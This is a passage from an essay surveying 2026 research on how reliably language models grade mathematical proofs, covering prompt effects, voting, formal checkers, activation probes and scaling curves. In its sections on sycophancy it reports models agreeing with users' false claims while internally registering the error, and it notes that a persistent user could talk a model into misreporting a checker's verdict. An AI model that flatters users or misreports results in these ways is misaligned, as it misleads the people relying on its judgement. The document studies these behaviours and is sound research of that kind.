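In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors that matched deductions in the marking scheme. This gave them 48 flawed proofs with human grades. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

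Two human annotators reached an agreement score of 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53. But some small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed better with the human grades without the extra material. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often could not follow the reference solution and invented content. Relevant text can therefore distract a model that is too weak to use it.

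They also tried three prompt templates from earlier research. All three use a grading scale from 0 to 7, and the models had the same reference solutions and marking schemes each time, so switching templates comes close to changing only irrelevant context. Depending on the template, Kimi-K2.5 overrated the proofs by 2.14 to 2.86 points on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash underrated them by 0.69 to 1.15. The averages for the other two models moved by 0.3 and 0.4 points.

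Some of this may be legitimate, since a template can imply a stricter or more lenient standard, and 48 proofs are too few to draw firm conclusions from small differences. Still, Ma and colleagues found that telling three models to apply the marking scheme strictly lowered their grades by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. Changing the template, which nobody intended as a change of standard, had at least as large an effect in most of the models Ospanov and colleagues tested.

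### Grading proofs of false statements

A marking scheme for a proof is written on the assumption that the statement is true, and it can mislead the grader when the statement is false. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models solve 272 university-level problems and 48 experts grade the solutions from 0 to 1. Seven models then graded the same solutions, using a marking scheme for each problem. With 0.9 or more counted as a pass, even GPT-5.2 Pro, the grader closest to the experts overall, passed 38.0 per cent of the solutions that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8 per cent.

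A few of the problems turned out to be false. One was about minimum spanning trees, which connect every point of a network with the lowest total link weight. The task was to prove that such a tree is unique exactly when two properties hold, but the first property is not necessary. Some solvers gave a valid counterexample instead. DeepSeek-V3 marked the counterexample correct but scored the solution 0.75 because the task was to write a proof. Gemini 3 Pro deducted 0.1 for a similar reason.

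In an algebra problem, solvers claimed to prove a false statement by asserting that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, in which every ideal consists of the multiples of a single element. This is false because the polynomials with no constant term form an ideal with no single generator. The experts gave the solutions 0. GPT-5.2 Pro called the argument sound and gave 0.9, and nearly all the other graders gave the same score.

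Only the algebra case is clearly a wrong verdict about mathematics. In the spanning-tree case, the graders judged the mathematics correctly but treated refusing the task as a fault, which is a poor standard for a mathematical benchmark. The graders' explanations are weak evidence of why they chose their scores, because Gonzalez and colleagues asked for the justifications in a second request, after the scores.

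These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such grades occur, and they don't measure context dependence because there was no neutral version of the prompt. Some of the human grades were also odd. On a problem that asked for an apparently impossible type of Venn diagram, an expert wrote that one solution was wrong but gave it a grade of 0.75.

Better instructions can remove the misleading assumption when someone already knows that a statement is false. MathArena tells the grader that each statement in its collection of false research claims is false, and supplies the true original where it has one. The instructions in *Beyond Benchmarks* give 2 points to a solver who says openly that the statement is false or misstated, and 1 point to a solver who quietly changes it into something provable. A user who sends a model an unproved conjecture cannot provide this information.

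Graders may also give too little weight to relevant instructions. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second marking scheme, which penalised advanced theorems used without proof. The correlation between its grades and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, and they conclude that the model's own standard for a good proof largely overrides the instructions. The comparison is not ideal. The experts had used only the first scheme, so a grader that followed the second perfectly should have agreed with them less. Average grades did fall under the stricter scheme, from 0.957 to 0.926 for solutions by Gemini 3 Pro, but without expert grades under that scheme, we can't tell how far they should have fallen.

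### Voting

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question several times. Suppose that each grade is the right grade plus a bias b, caused by the prompt, and a random error with standard deviation σ. The average of n independent grades then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ² / n

If b is 2 and σ is 1.5, the typical error (the square root of this quantity) is 2.5 points for a single grade and 2.03 points for the average of 16 grades. Averaging more grades never brings it below 2 points.

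Ospanov and colleagues compared single grades with the most common of 16 grades. The table shows the average difference from the human grades under one of their templates.

| Grader | Single grade | Most common of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +2.24 | +2.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.35 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.73 | +1.81 |

The researchers used a low temperature, 0.1, so there was little sampling noise for voting to remove. Voting also sometimes changes the bias, because the most common grade can differ from the average grade. Under another template, voting reduced Kimi-K2.5's bias from 2.86 to 2.34, the largest change among the four models.

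Ma and colleagues found that averaging five grades from o3 reduced its typical error from 1.265 to 1.169. If the five runs were independent, the formula implies that about four-fifths of the squared error would remain however many grades were averaged. This estimate is rough because they calculated the error separately for each problem and then averaged the results. o3's average grade was almost exactly right, so the remaining error comes from consistently overrating some proofs and underrating others, not from a general bias.

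Changing the prompt between votes can help more than repeating the same one. Ospanov and colleagues propose MABGrader, a method that prompts a model to defend each of the eight possible grades in turn. The same model then rates how fair each defence is, and the program collects more ratings for the grades that look most promising. Each request for a defence presupposes a different grade, so the effects of these presuppositions can partly cancel out.

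With this method, the average bias fell to +0.20 for Kimi-K2.5 and +0.34 for Gemini 3 Pro. It hardly changed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Qwen3.5-27B went from overrating the proofs to underrating them by 0.98 points. Individual grades can be wrong even when the average bias is small, and Kimi-K2.5's kappa was still only 0.35. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it cannot be used in this form on a new theorem.

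### A fresh context

Starting a new conversation removes the user's earlier objections and the model's own earlier claims. Removing the model's claims can matter a great deal. DeepSeek found that a model that had just written a proof overlooked flaws that a separately run verifier easily detected.

Asking a grader to reconsider in the same context did little to improve its accuracy. Ma and colleagues had models grade a proof, criticise their own assessment and then give a final grade with all of this text still in context. The average error of o3 fell slightly, from 1.11 to 1.06, and that of o4-mini rose from 1.40 to 1.42. They also tried having the model first decide whether the proof was correct and list its errors, then use the list to choose a grade. Compared with grading in one step, this reduced o4-mini's error from 1.37 to 1.25 but increased o3's from 0.96 to 1.07.

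A new conversation does not help if the user pastes in the same prompt. Model A, the imaginary checker from earlier, calls a certain valid proof flawed 70 per cent of the time when the prompt presupposes an error. In ten new chats with that prompt, it would wrongly call the proof flawed about seven times. Karagila avoided this in his second chat because he also changed the question.

Varying the request is more informative. A user could ask for the mistake in one chat, for a defence of the proof in a second, and for a neutral assessment in a third. If the verdicts differ, the user knows not to rely on any one of them, but still doesn't know which is right. If they agree, the request probably did not determine the verdict, but the model may have made the same error in all three chats.

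### Checking one step at a time

Even with a fresh context and a neutral prompt, a grader still reads the whole proof, and a proof can be persuasive without being right. Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which their best grader had often made mistakes. It sometimes gave high scores to arguments in which a central claim was false but which copied the structure of the marking scheme or used an elaborate framework. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave slightly higher grades to proofs with denser mathematical notation, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such pattern, which makes it less likely that the denser proofs were simply better.

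Step-by-step verification keeps the grader from seeing the whole persuasive proof. A program splits the proof into steps and gives the grader one at a time, with only the earlier results that the step relies on. The proof passes if every step passes and the last one is the theorem. In one proof that Ma and colleagues discuss, DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed that a certain function is never negative, and this error ruins the argument. The grader often treated false claims of this kind as missing explanations and gave partial credit. A grader shown the claim alone would have no surrounding argument to reward.

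Splitting a proof into steps also gives the grader more chances to reject it wrongly. If a grader wrongly rejects 0.5 per cent of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it will reject 39 per cent of sound proofs with 100 steps. Taking the majority of three independent votes on each step would reduce the share of sound proofs rejected to about 0.7 per cent. Voting helps only to the extent that the errors are random, because a step that the model systematically misreads will fail however often the program repeats the question.

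Some faults are hard to see in any single step. In an attempt at an olympiad problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro built an elaborate argument about heights without verifying that certain paths do not cross. To catch such an omission, a grader has to check whether each claim follows from the earlier ones, not just whether it is true. Gonzalez and colleagues describe a number theory problem that experts thought clearly called for a proof without the prime number theorem. Some models assumed that theorem, which made the question pointless, though every step of such a solution could pass. Step-by-step checking can also be too strict, because models sometimes try a wrong approach and then start again with a correct one. Expert graders ignore the false start, but a program that requires every step to be right would reject the proof.

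Language models also tend to fill in what a step leaves out. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example from a logic puzzle in which a solver concludes that something is "controlled" because it is "operational" and has "dispensers", without citing the rule that connects these facts. Language-model graders accepted the step, while a formal verifier rejected it. Many human readers would accept it too, since the puzzle included the missing rule. But a model that fills gaps this readily may also fill one with a false rule. Showing the model less of the problem removes one source of such rules, but it could still supply them from what it learned in training.

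### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker also works step by step, but without a language model. Its verdict depends only on the axioms, the proof, and the formal statement with the definitions it uses, so its D is zero.

Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different. A statement can also have conditions that nothing satisfies. "Every natural number below zero is prime" has a valid formal proof because there are no such numbers. The checker is right to accept these proofs, but a careless reader could misunderstand what they prove.

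Gonzalez and colleagues considered using Lean for their benchmark but decided against it, partly because a model could produce a valid proof of a statement that was weaker than the intended one or simply different, and an expert would have to notice. They also thought that current models struggled to write formal proofs at that level. The second objection has been much weaker since Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but the first remains.

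A different mismatch arose with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof on 8 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed in a study published online on 6 October that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

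If Hansen is right, the formal statement was the intended one and the theorem is true, but Lean's acceptance does not show that the paper's proof is valid. A mathematician who wants to learn the paper's method or adapt one of its lemmas still has to check the written argument. Once Lean has accepted the formal proof, comparing the formal statement with the informal theorem is enough to establish the theorem. To say that "Lean has verified the proof", one also has to compare the formal proof with the written one.

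Both comparisons involve ordinary language, so context could sway a language model that makes them. A prompt such as "Confirm that this Lean code matches the paper" presupposes the answer. But comparing the statements is usually a much smaller task than checking the proof. The Riemann Hypothesis takes a few lines to state, plus the definitions behind it, so experts could vet the statement without reading all of Alpöge's proof. Comparing the proofs is harder because it involves the full length of both.

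### Whether a checked system refutes the structural view

In a system where a language model writes formal proofs and a program reports "verified" only if Lean accepts one, a misleading prompt cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof. If someone asks for a proof of a false theorem, as Petrov and colleagues did in their benchmark, the system will keep failing as long as the formal statement is faithful to the original and the axioms are consistent.

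The context can still affect whether the system succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model proves a true theorem in 5 per cent of attempts after a neutral prompt, but in only 2 per cent after a user has insisted that the theorem is false. The chances of a "verified" verdict differ by 3 percentage points after one attempt and by almost 13 points after 100 independent attempts (99.4 against 86.7 per cent). After 500 attempts the gap is less than 0.01 points, because the system almost certainly succeeds in both contexts.

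A search for a proof succeeds if one attempt is correct and the checker accepts it, so enough attempts remove the effect of the context unless the context prevents the model from ever finding a proof. Voting differs because adding votes settles the result on the verdict that the context makes most likely, even if it is wrong. With a limited number of attempts, a search may still report "not found" in one conversation and "verified" in another, but "not found" does not mean that the theorem is false.

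None of this refutes the structural view, which is about language models. The model in this system could be as context dependent as before, and Lean is not a language model. The system does refute a broader claim that people sometimes draw from the structural view, that anything built on such a model must also give unstable verdicts. A minimum flip rate for the model would not imply a minimum rate of false certificates.

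A defender of the structural view can also accept that Lean ignores irrelevant context and still doubt that training would produce a language model that does the same. Tanswell and Berg point out that a model using an outside program still has to report the result correctly. If the model passes on Lean's verdict in a chat, a persistent user might talk it into misreporting that verdict, so the program should show the verdict to the user directly.

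A formal check is least useful for requests like Karagila's. His proof was in ordinary mathematical prose, and someone would first have to translate it into Lean. A successful translation would show that the theorem is true, and would support the paper's argument if it followed that argument closely. A failed translation might mean that the proof has a gap, that the library lacks the necessary set theory, or only that the model could not do the translation. Deciding between these explanations again requires judging an informal proof, and a language model's judgement could be influenced by how the user asked.

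## Whether a stable judgement lies behind a changing verdict

A model that calls a proof valid in one conversation and flawed in another may have changed its internal assessment of the proof, or it may have kept the same assessment and stated a different verdict. The two cases can look the same from outside. The imaginary models used earlier to explain the effect of training include one of each kind. The reader who follows Bayes' rule thinks a proof is less likely to be valid after a request to find the mistake. The model trained to please sometimes gives the verdict the user seems to expect, whatever it has concluded.

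If the model's internal assessment stays the same when its verdict changes, the fault lies in how the model expresses that assessment. This looks easier to train away, because the developer only has to tie the verdict more closely to the assessment, without improving the model's mathematics. A stable assessment would also be evidence against the second premise of the structural argument, that nothing in the model shields its mathematics from the rest of the context, whereas a changing assessment would support that premise. Researchers cannot tell from replies alone whether the assessment changes, so they examine the numbers that the network computes while producing a reply.

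### Reading a judgement from activations

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. To read a judgement from them, a researcher shows the model many answers known to be right or wrong and records the activations at one point, such as just before the verdict. One simple method averages the lists for the right answers, averages those for the wrong answers, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction w. A new answer with activations h then receives the score

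w · h = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ

and a high score means that its activations resemble those for right answers. Researchers call this a linear probe or readout.

They usually measure its quality by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. If three right answers score 9, 6 and 4, and two wrong ones score 5 and 2, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC can also be calculated for a verdict, using the model's relative preference for one reply over the other as the score.

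AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. If a presupposing prompt lowered every proof's score by the same amount, most verdicts might change from "valid" to "flawed" without changing AUROC. A steady AUROC therefore shows that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but not that the assessment of each answer has stayed the same.

### Negated questions and reversed answer codes

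In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how a model had to express its verdict on the same item. Each model answered a question and then judged its own answer. In the ordinary version, it said "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer was correct. In others, it had to say whether the answer was incorrect, or use a reversed code in which "No", "False" or "0" meant correct.

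A readout fitted to the ordinary version did badly on most of the others, because the activations just before a verdict also reflect the word the model is about to produce. To separate the judgement from the wording of the reply, the researchers gave a model the same item under two instructions and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Only the instruction had changed, so the difference reflected how the model had to reply. Across many items, these differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight. The researchers removed those directions from the readout and called what remained the isolated judgement.

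The title calls the method "label-free" because finding the directions requires no marked answers, although the researchers did use marked answers to fit the original readout. The table gives the AUROC of each measure on four altered versions, none of which the researchers used to find the directions.

| Instruction | Verdict | Original readout | Isolated judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
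| Is the answer incorrect? | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
| "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 |

Across the four altered versions, the verdict's AUROC fell by an average of 0.127 and the isolated judgement's by only 0.024. These results come from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. Results were similar for six other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

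Of the four question sets, only GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, is mathematical. The others cover science, trivia and academic subjects, and separate tests covered whether one statement follows from another and whether a reply is safe. On GSM8K, negating the question lowered the verdict's AUROC by 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.03 in Llama and Mistral, and not at all in Qwen2.5-14B. The average drop was 0.05, compared with 0.15 on the other sets, so the effect also appears in mathematics but is smaller. With the ordinary question, Llama's activations separated right from wrong GSM8K answers better than its verdicts did (0.966 against 0.852).

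AUROC cannot show whether individual assessments stayed the same, so another of the tests is more informative. Jang and colleagues fitted the readout to a model's own ordinary verdicts instead of the marks, then applied the isolated version to the model's activations under the negated question. Even on items where the model's two verdicts contradicted each other, this readout predicted the ordinary verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. The information behind the ordinary verdict was therefore still easy to read from the activations while the model was stating the opposite.

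The disruption also appears late in the network. Halfway through the layers, the original readout had an AUROC of about 0.78 under the ordinary question, the negated question and the code in which "No" means correct. Nine-tenths of the way through, it was 0.81 under the ordinary question but 0.63 and 0.65 under the other two.

All this is good evidence of a fault in expression, but the change of context was unusually mild. A negated question is relevant context because it determines which word is the right reply, but it gives the model no reason to doubt the answer and no user to please. The prompt "Find the mistake in this proof" gives it both, so it might change the model's assessment of the proof as well as its verdict.

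### Assessments that change during a conversation

A longer conversation can change the internal signal itself. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a readout to Google's Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions on basic facts. They then compared its scores for the two possible replies to each question. At first the true reply scored higher, but the false reply scored higher after a few exchanges in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave false replies.

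That reversal might only mean that the readout was tracking the expected reply. To try to isolate the judgement, the researchers therefore refitted the readout with added opposite-day examples, so that it had to pick out the true reply whichever one the model was supposed to give. They then replayed two existing conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which it described the powers of chakras and ended up calling itself a god.

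The readout still worked on general questions after these conversations, but on questions about the topic under discussion it scored false replies higher than true ones. The model's replies also changed, with accuracy falling from 77.8 per cent to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's activations adapt to the role it is playing. When two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, the signal switched with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The shift was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and slight in the 4B version, so within this family the shift grew with model size.

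A reversed score may mean that the model's assessment changed, or that the direction that once separated true from false replies came to represent something else. The experiment cannot rule out the second possibility. It also measured the activations after supplying the reply, so it does not show that the signal would have caused the model to give that reply. It used only a few conversations, none of them about mathematics. But Karagila's exchange, in which ChatGPT defended one position for many turns, is more like these conversations than like a negated question.

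### What a user's opinion changes

Studies of sycophancy test social pressure directly, and their results conflict on whether the model's assessment survives it. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) ranked the attention heads in each of twelve open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. In the typical model, two-thirds of the top heads appeared in both rankings.

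Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B made it agree with false opinions more often, up from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy on factual statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. Pandey concludes that the models register the user's error and agree anyway. A similar test on Qwen3-8B provides little evidence, because the model's factual accuracy was 50 per cent before and after, no better than guessing on true-or-false questions.

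Training experiments give the strongest support for treating a changing verdict as a fault of expression. Pandey's training against sycophancy cut its rate by 93 per cent in Mistral-7B and 46 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, but a readout of the internal signal worked about as well as before. Behaviour can evidently improve substantially without the model gaining a new ability to detect the error.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* that a user's opinion acts at an earlier stage. They used science questions that a model answered correctly until the user added a remark such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They copied the last token's activations from the run without the remark into the run with it, one layer at a time, and checked whether the right answer returned.

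In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to have an effect around layer 12 of 32. No answer pulled ahead of the others until after layer 16, and when the opinion was present, the answer that did was wrong. On average, the right answer did not lead at any earlier layer. The opinion therefore seems to change the model's assessment as it forms, rather than override one already made. Switching off a few of the early heads that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy, although the signal was spread over more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

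When the user asked only "Are you sure?", just four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as for a stated opinion. Several others encoded the original correct answer and apparently suppressed it. This looks more like a failure to express a stable judgement. But the model's first reply was still in the conversation, so these heads may have encoded that reply rather than a fresh assessment.

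The two studies are compatible if one part of a network represents the user's claim as false while the parts that select an answer choose one that matches the claim. The network would then have no single internal judgement that could be stable or unstable. Chen and colleagues excluded mathematics because they expected multi-step calculations to involve other mechanisms, and Pandey's questions were trivia. The tests described earlier showed that models accept false theorems, but neither study shows whether the models represent those theorems as false when they accept them.

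### How much evidence a judgement is worth

Even when a model gives the same assessment in two conversations, new evidence may change it more in one than in the other. Suppose an observer who starts with no view about a coin sees k heads in n tosses. The observer's probability of heads on the next toss is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the first estimate to 0.6 but the second only to 0.51.

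In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such coins to measure how firmly models hold an estimate. They described some tosses, added new ones, and used the change in the model's estimate to calculate how many tosses the old estimate counted as. For an ideal observer, 64 tosses count as 64, whether the text lists every outcome or gives only the totals. Across nine open models, 64 tosses counted as between 20 and 53 when listed and between 9 and 151 when given as totals, depending partly on how the question was worded. Models with 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion.

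Li and colleagues propose that the models work out the weight of the evidence from the text each time, rather than storing a count of it. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the totals, 64 tosses counted as between 58 and 67, whether they were presented as a list or as totals. When a model wrote down a wrong total, its answer reflected the error. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to 64 in both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

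As in the coin case, a model's reading of a proof has a strength, which the Bayesian example called L. If models recover that strength from the text too, a model could think a proof 90 per cent likely to be valid in two conversations but change its verdict after an objection in only one of them. Writing out the check should then make the verdict harder to overturn, whether or not the check is right. This would fit the earlier finding that pushback overturned Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts less often when the conversation already contained a derivation, even one with a planted mistake.

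### Whether the model uses the signal

Finding information from the prompt in a model's final state is unsurprising, because that state almost certainly retains the whole prompt. The important question is whether the model uses the information to produce its verdict, since a researcher may be able to read a signal that plays no part in it.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied this using maths problems from the MATH-500 test. A readout of Qwen2.5-3B's activations predicted, with an AUROC of 0.95, whether a written solution had reached the right answer. The model's stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

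Four attempts to improve the answers with this signal had little or no success. In one, the model wrote 12 solutions to each problem and the readout chose the one least likely to be wrong. This gave the right answer 62 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a majority vote. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is a by-product of the computation and does not influence it.

Another explanation is that the readout partly detects hard problems, which would not help it choose between solutions to the same problem. The gap in scores between right and wrong solutions to the same problem was modest, equivalent to an AUROC of only about 0.65 if the scores were normally distributed. The researchers' most drastic test replaced the activations with those from a correct solution, or blended the two, which in one setting cut accuracy from 65 per cent to zero. But such a transplant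 disturbs much else in the network, so its failure is weak evidence about this particular signal.

Jang and colleagues have some evidence that models use what the readout measures. Shifting a model's activations along the readout direction, from one standard deviation below their original position to one above it, raised the share of verdicts of "correct" by 9.3 percentage points, while shifts along random directions had almost no effect. However, they tested the original readout, not the isolated judgement, so the stable part may not be the part that affects the verdict.

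Findings from one model may not apply to another. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained a readout to recognise when a model had given in to a user on a factual question, then applied it to questions of opinion. Its AUROC was 0.91 in Gemma-3-12B but 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models that reason before answering. In one Llama model, sycophancy was much easier to detect from activations than from the written text, but in a Falcon model it seemed to lie mainly in the wording.

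The evidence is even less direct for frontier models. None of these studies read the activations of a model with more than 72 billion parameters, and the commercial models in the coin experiment could be tested only through their replies. Current models also tend to reason at length, whereas Jang and colleagues asked for a verdict of a single word or short sentence. If a model has already written a page describing a flaw that does not exist, activations read just before its verdict will reflect that page as well as the proof.

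## Observations that would separate the two views

An experimenter can test the two views without looking inside a model, by counting flips, but only where the views predict different counts.

### What each view predicts

On the weakest reading, "structural" means only that the model computes its verdict from the whole context. That could be true no matter how often the verdict flips when the context changes, so no experiment on verdicts could refute it.

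An experimenter can show that some context breaks a model's mathematical judgement by finding one, but a failed search does not show that there is none. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible contexts of ten tokens, which is too many to test, so only a mathematical proof about a particular model could rule out such a context.

The claim that context changes every model's verdicts at some minimum rate above zero cannot be refuted, because that rate could always be too low for the largest feasible test to detect. The claim becomes testable once someone specifies the minimum rate, the items and the contexts. For example, someone might claim that every language model that judges at least 95 per cent of a set of proofs correctly will change its verdict on at least 2 per cent of them when the request presupposes a mistake. A sufficiently accurate model with a rate of 0.5 per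 cent would refute this, but no number of models above 2 per cent would prove it, since a later model might have a lower rate.

The opposing view, that scaling or training will eventually make context dependence negligible, also has a version that no result can refute, because its supporters can answer any disappointing result by asking for more of either. To make it testable, they have to name a rate of context dependence and a compute budget, such as less than 0.1 per cent with 100 times the training compute of a particular model. Missing that target would refute the forecast but not the general belief.

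### A scaling curve

Suppose a developer trains a series of models, each with ten times the compute of the previous one, and measures the flip rate on the same set of proofs. The rate might halve at every step. Alternatively, it might start at 20 per cent and only the part above a 2 per cent floor might halve, so the rate after k steps would be 2 + 18/2ᵏ per cent.

| Step | No floor (%) | 2% floor (%) | Items needed |
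|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 7,500 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 900 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 3.13 | 540 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 2.56 | 380 |

The last column shows roughly how many items an experimenter needs at that step to have an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the floor, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, if there is none. If p is the rate with the floor and q the rate without it, this number is about

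n = [(1.96 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]²

The first steps of the curve provide little evidence about a floor because the two rates are so close. The calculation also assumes that the experimenter knows how fast the rate should fall. A series with no floor that kept 60 per cent of its flips at each step would go from 20 to 12, 7.2 and 4.3 per cent. The last value, at step 3, is almost the same as the floor curve's. At step 5 the rates would be 1.6 per cent without a floor and 2.6 per cent with one, and telling them apart would take about 1,700 items. Measuring more steps may therefore be more useful than adding items.

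Finding no flips in 300 items shows only that the true flip rate is below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is 0.99 per cent. A model with a rate of 0.5 per cent would produce no flips 22 per cent of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent at the same confidence takes about 3,000 items. These must be separate problems, because 300 rewordings of ten proofs provide little more information than the ten proofs.

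In one test, Aravindan and Kejriwal padded partial solutions to school problems with irrelevant remarks, such as a character's favourite number. Qwen3-235B solved all 100 problems with and without the padding, but this result is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 3 per cent.

Sampling noise can also create an apparent floor. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) used at least 30 samples per question to separate consistent errors from random variation, and found that random variation accounted for a larger share of the errors on questions where models reasoned for longer. With 30 samples, the estimated probability for a single item still has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so an experimenter has to average over many items and subtract the noise.

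If the corrected rate falls below a floor named in advance, that floor is refuted. If it levels off at a similar value in several model families trained in different ways, that would be evidence for a floor. Levelling off in just one family might only reflect how its developer trained it.

### Faulty items that look like a floor

A curve can also level off because of flaws in the test items. If 4 per cent of them are ambiguous and context changes the model's judgement on half of these, however good the model is, the flip rate will never fall below 2 per cent. Wrong labels create a similar problem in tests that count errors. If 2 per cent of the supposedly false theorems are true, a perfect model will be marked wrong for proving them.

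*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* includes a survey of benchmarks that fits its theory of a reliability ceiling. On mathematics benchmarks with exact checks, the top scores that had levelled off were all nearly perfect, while most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum. These scores measure accuracy rather than flip rates, but if the flip rate on a mathematical test levels off above zero, they are a reason to check the test items before blaming the models.

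To estimate the share of faulty items, an experimenter could give two experts all the items on which the largest model flipped, mixed with a random sample of the others, without saying which are which. The random sample is used to estimate how common faults are in the whole set, and mixing it in keeps the experts from finding fault only with items they know the model flipped on. If one expert marks 12 items as faulty, the other marks 10, and they agree on 8, they have found 14 between them, and the standard estimate of the true number is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, assuming that they overlook faults independently.

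Removing faulty items can change the flip rate substantially. Suppose a model flips on 17 of 400 items, or 4.25 per cent, and a full review finds 20 faulty items in the set, including 8 of the 17. The rate on the remaining items is 9 out of 380, or 2.4 per cent. At step 3 of the example, the corrected result would match the curve without a floor instead of the floor curve. The experimenter would then have to remove the same 20 items at all the other steps and refit the curve.

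### Published fits against model size

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to results from seven Cerebras-GPT models (111 million to 13 billion weights) and six Pythia models (410 million to 12 billion). They placed a short text before a factual prompt such as "The capital of Germany is" and measured how much the text raised the model's score for a wrong answer that appeared in it. The text was a false statement (that the capital is Munich), a related true statement, an unrelated true statement or a single random word.

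The fit to the increase in score is a power law, a × Nᵇ, where N is the number of weights. If b is negative, the text has less effect on larger models. The last two columns of the table show the changes from the smallest to the largest Cerebras-GPT model. The lead is the right answer's score minus the wrong word's score when the text is present.

| Text before the prompt | b, Cerebras-GPT | b, Pythia | Boost to wrong word | Lead of right answer |
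|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | −0.33 | −0.26 | 9.69 → 2.30 | −5.53 → 1.03 |
| Related truth | −0.14 | −0.09 | 7.06 → 3.90 | −4.09 → 4.37 |
| Unrelated truth | +0.09 | +0.08 | 3.02 → 4.61 | 3.33 → 5.96 |
| Random word | +0.22 | +0.16 | 0.82 → 1.97 | 5.54 → 8.24 |

Larger models resisted false statements better, but irrelevant words had more influence on their scores. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that scaling alone does not remove sensitivity to context. However, a larger influence on scores does not necessarily change more answers. The larger models also scored the right answer much higher, so its lead over the wrong word grew even with irrelevant text present. After a random word, the average lead made the right answer about 250 times as likely as that word in the smallest model and about 3,800 times as likely in the largest. The lead can still be small on individual questions,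 so how often irrelevant text changes the answer would have to be measured separately.

The fitted formula has no floor, but the data cannot rule one out. For false statements, the power law explains 99.8 per cent of the variation among the Pythia models on a logarithmic scale. Subtracting a floor of 0.5 from the six published values and refitting gives the same figure, and a floor of 1.0, about half the largest model's value, gives 99.5 per cent. These are also small, old models recalling facts, so the exponents are weak evidence of how current models judge proofs.

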